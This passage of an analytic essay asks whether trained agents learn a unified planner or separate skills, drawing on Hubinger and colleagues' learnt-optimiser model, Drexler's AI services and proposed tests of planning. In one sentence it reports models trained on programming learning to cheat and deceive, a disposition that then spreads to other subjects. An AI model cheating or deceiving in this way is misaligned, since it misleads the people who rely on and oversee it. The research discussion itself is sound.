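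Their first reason is that a search can adapt to a situation that training never covered. They illustrate this with a simple model. Finding a good policy means ruling out bad ones, and each *bit* of optimisation halves the set of candidates that remain. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's response to each of $N$ situations, or on building a search that supplies $x$ bits in whichever situation the network meets. Building that search costs $f(x)$ bits. If every situation needs a completely different policy, training has to divide the tuning among all $N$, so each situation receives

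$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

We assume that training picks the $x$ that maximizes this total. To see what happens as $N$ grows, suppose for illustration that $P = 2000$ and $f(x) = 5x^2$.

| Situations | Bits from search | Bits from tuning | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 199.5 | 200.5 | 200 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2 |

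With ten situations, a search adds almost nothing. With a thousand, it supplies ten times as much optimisation as tuning could.

In this model $N$ counts situations, which may have little to do with the number of tasks. Thirty mazes with fixed maps may present fewer distinct problems than a single task that generates a new maze every time. The agent with the clearest signs of learnt planning had trained only on Sokoban, but on many different boards. If the model is right, the number of tasks an agent has learnt is a poor guide to whether it has learnt to search.

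Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable simplifications, and two of these simplifications favour search. One is the assumption that tuning for one situation never helps in another. In practice, a habit such as avoiding walls is useful in every maze, and this kind of sharing is also what reduces the effort of learning in the earlier example of shared perception. The other is the assumption that building a search takes the same effort however many situations there are. They argue that a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it is applied, though they grant that the effort won't be completely independent of the environment. It could depend heavily on the environment if the agent has to learn the rules of every game before it can search for good moves.

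Their second reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a network of limited size has to fit as much performance as it can into its weights. A general method for finding a path takes up much less room than a list of every turn through a long maze. Training might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one. On this view, limited capacity is a reason to expect unified competence, which is nearly the opposite of the argument from interference.

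However, compression does not have to produce a search algorithm. "Keep your left hand on the wall" is a shorter rule than most search algorithms, and it solves any maze whose walls are all connected. An agent that follows this rule can handle thousands of new mazes without comparing routes, but the rule would not help it reach a goal in the middle of an open room.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe pressures against learnt search. Search takes time to run, so a limit on computation favours responses worked out in advance during training. Developers also tend to use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours such responses too. Search may also be hard to learn by gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, because half a search algorithm may be useless.

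In the earlier example, the planner's first 10 units might earn no reward until they were all in place, while each separate skill would earn reward as soon as training built it. An agent learning thirty tasks could then end up with thirty skills, even though a planner would use fewer units. If the network had room for only 27 units, three tasks would remain unlearnt, which would leave some pressure to find a more compact solution. But gradient descent might still find no gradual route to one.

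### General capability from many services

Drexler's alternative to a single general agent is *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a sentence or proposing a design. When no existing service can perform a task, a service that develops other services can create one that does. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that the collection as a whole is generally intelligent because it can perform any task, including creating a service for a new one.

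Drexler sees little to gain from combining chemistry, financial management and customer relations in one system, because they have little day-to-day information in common. Separate systems can also learn in parallel, and developers can test them one at a time.

Drexler's services can share knowledge, so his proposal is closer to shared perception with separate policies than to a set of unconnected skills. A self-driving car, for example, needs to know that a child may chase a ball into the road. Children chase balls rarely on roads but often in playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour, with experience of many settings, could supply that knowledge to the car and to other systems.

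Hubinger and colleagues cite Drexler's services as a possible way to make learnt optimisers less likely, because each system would train on a restricted task. The two sides agree on this point, but they disagree more about what happens when developers train one system on everything.

A broader argument for specialisation is that generality puts an agent at a disadvantage. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, an agent with a narrow purpose can ignore features of the world that don't affect its reward and exploit patterns that recur in its domain. The post traces this to "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is better than all the others across every possible problem. Real tasks are a small and orderly part of all possible problems, so the theorems don't show how large this disadvantage is. The post treats it as the deciding factor between a few general systems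 and many specialised ones.

Language models have since made general systems look more efficient. Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, points out that training a new model from scratch for every task is very wasteful if acceptable performance takes around $10^{25}$ operations. Training one *foundation model* on broad data and then adapting it to each task with a little more training takes less computation. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), a review of the 2019 report, Drexler reached a similar view. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened the argument that a single general system would be too complex. Drexler still expected developers to specialise such models for particular tasks, and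 noted that a general model makes this easier.

These updates concern how hard it is to acquire knowledge. A foundation model uses the same knowledge of language and the world for many tasks, which is strong evidence of sharing across tasks but doesn't show that the model has a common procedure for pursuing goals.

The discussion under Barnett's post shows how easily the two get confused. One commenter argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already close to a unified agent because its copies shared the same memories and broadly the same values, and were not modular. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a general but bounded service because its copies did not coordinate to achieve long-term goals. Both descriptions could be correct, since one concerns what the copies have in common and the other how they act, but neither explains how GPT-4 found its answers.

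### Whether separate skills can add up to goal pursuit

The final premise seems almost obvious at first. Suppose an agent has one skill for opening drawers, another for pressing buttons, and a simple switch that chooses between them based on what the agent sees. If someone asks it to clear a table, it has no way to work out what to do. Adding more skills would let it perform more tasks, but it would still have no method for handling a goal that none of them covers.

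The answer depends on what selects the skills. Suppose the switch is replaced with a selector that predicts where each skill would lead and searches for a sequence that ends at the goal. Thirty skills can form $30^5$, or about 24 million, sequences of five. Each skill may still be rigid and specific to the task in which the agent learnt it, but the agent has unified competence because it uses the same procedure for every goal.

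Interference between skills doesn't show how the agent chooses among them. Separating the skills might even make it easier to learn a selector that plans, because choosing a sequence of five skills is a much smaller search problem than choosing 500 individual movements, and reliable skills have more predictable results.

Drexler recognises this possibility for services, warning in his 2019 report that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He adds that no sharp line divides agents from other systems, and warns that people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. A collection of bounded services can therefore be dangerous if whatever coordinates them pursues such a goal.

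The phrase "goal-pursuer" is also ambiguous. It can mean a system that can serve whatever goal it receives, or one that has goals of its own. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that a system with general ability doesn't have its own goals by default. Animals have drives to preserve themselves because evolution selected whole organisms for survival, whereas training selects weights for performance on tasks, and the system's own survival is not part of the objective. A highly capable system might therefore act only when someone gives it a task or a role.

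This supports a conclusion similar to that of the interference argument but doesn't depend on interference, so it would apply even to an agent with one excellent planner. Drexler allows that goal-directed behaviour can still arise, such as from reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of people in the training data or a design that maintains goals over time. These exceptions cover much of what developers do, but learning to win a game does not necessarily give a system the goal of playing it.

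Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that a system must keep finding ways round obstacles to finish a long task, and that steering persistently towards an outcome is much of what people mean by wanting it. One commenter objected that a person can draw up plans to destroy the world without wanting to carry them out. Another replied that the issue is instead whether a system could do such work without wanting anything at all.

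The disagreement is partly about whether the goal has to be in the model itself. A participant in the same discussion agreed that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding program tries to give them some. If that is right, the prompt can supply the goal while the model supplies the ability to pursue it, and interference during training could at most be evidence about that ability.

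### Three agents with the same scores

Three hypothetical agents have trained on the same thirty tasks in a simulated house, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and stacking boxes. Each task comes with a written instruction, and every agent scores 80% on every task.

The first is a switchboard that uses the instruction and what it sees to pick one of thirty policies, which share no weights. The second has one perception system that recognises keys, doors and boxes, and thirty separate policies that use its output. The third has a single planner that works out from the instruction how the house should end up, predicts the effects of its actions, and chooses actions that lead there.

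Scores can't distinguish an agent that plans from one that uses stored responses. A score depends on which actions the agent takes in the situations it meets during the test, and a stored response can produce the same action as a plan. In distillation, a student could learn to copy a planner's moves without learning to plan. Listing the scores for each of the thirty tasks would be no more informative than giving the average, because the two agents would have the same score on every task. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that whether something is an optimiser depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very effectively but doesn't search for ways to do so.

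Tests outside the training tasks are more informative, because an agent can only have stored responses from tasks it trained on. If a house has 100 starting positions and 100 possible targets, there are 10,000 combinations. An agent that trained on a small fraction of them and can handle the rest is unlikely to have stored a separate response for each.

| Intervention | Switchboard | Shared perception | Planner |
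|---|---|---|---|
| New goal in a familiar room | Runs a policy for some other task | Recognises the objects but has no policy for the goal | Finds a way to the goal |
| Task that combines two skills | Usually completes only one part | Usually completes only one part | Completes both parts |
| Damage to one part | Losing a policy affects one task | Losing perception affects every task | Losing the planner affects every task that needs a plan |

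The new goal could be to reach a window that the agents have often passed but never earned a reward for reaching. The room should be familiar because an unfamiliar one would also test what the agent knows about its surroundings. Gato gained nothing from pretraining when it learnt Boxing, but even an agent with a general planner might have gained little if it did not know what its punches would do. The agents should also get no further training, because a few hundred demonstrations would let the agent with shared perception learn a new policy quickly, and it might then be hard to distinguish from the planner.

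Both failure and success could still be misleading. An agent with a good planner might fail because the word "window" had never appeared in its instructions, so the word should occur in some other training task. An agent might also succeed without planning, since a policy learnt for walking to twenty places in the room may carry over to a twenty-first. Placing an obstacle across the direct route would help distinguish planning from this kind of transfer, especially if the agent has to move away from the window first to get round it.

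Tests of combined skills need similar care. Suppose the task is to fetch a key and then unlock a door. Once the agent is standing at the door with the key, the scene looks exactly like the start of the unlocking task, so the switchboard may select the right policy by accident. In a better task, the scene after the first step would suggest the wrong policy. For example, a box could block the door, so that the agent has to pick it up, put it aside and leave it there. If picking up a box had always led to stacking during training, the switchboard would probably start to stack.

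Success at combining skills doesn't prove that an agent searches for a way to combine them. Driscoll and colleagues' networks could combine familiar steps in a new task without searching. A convincing test of search would use many combinations and require the agent to work out the order itself.

Damage tests have to measure how the agent fails as well as how often, because disabling the switch, the perception system or the planner would each lower scores on many tasks. With a broken switch, the agent might stack boxes correctly when told to unlock the door. With broken perception, it would bump into walls and reach for things that weren't there. If only the planner were broken, it should still recognise objects and react to them, but fail when it had to plan several steps ahead. Researchers could check this by giving it simple and complicated versions of the same task.

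These interventions could also identify the agent that plans over fixed skills. It would reach the new goal if some sequence of its skills led there, and it could put the box aside before opening the door. But it would fail at a goal that required a movement none of its skills contained, such as sliding sideways through a narrow gap. An agent that planned individual movements might reach that goal.

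### When tasks do not interfere

Low interference doesn't show that an agent's skills are integrated, either, because separate skills should interfere little when the network has plenty of room. Suppose thirty separate skills occupy 30 units in a network with 1,000. They may use entirely different weights, in which case no task's updates can harm another.

The nearly perpendicular weight changes in language models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and on programming might add separate skills, or it might make small improvements to different parts of a shared method for solving problems. The spread of cheating and deception from programming to other subjects suggests that at least some of what a model learns is not tied to one task, although a shared disposition to deceive does not imply a shared method of planning.

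One can express how little interference reveals by comparing how likely it is under each description. If $D$ is an observation, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{separate} \mid D)}{P(\text{unified} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{separate})}{P(\text{unified})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{separate})}{P(D \mid \text{unified})}.$$

Suppose that 70% of agents with separate skills and 60% of those with unified competence would show harmful interference. Starting from even odds, the probability of separate skills should rise to about 54% if we observe interference and fall to about 43% if we don't. By contrast, suppose that 80% of agents with unified competence would reach the window by the blocked route, but only 5% of those with separate skills would. A success would then raise the probability of unified competence from 50% to 94%. These percentages are guesses, but the interference result would be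 informative only if one kind of agent were much more prone to interference than the other, and nobody has shown that.
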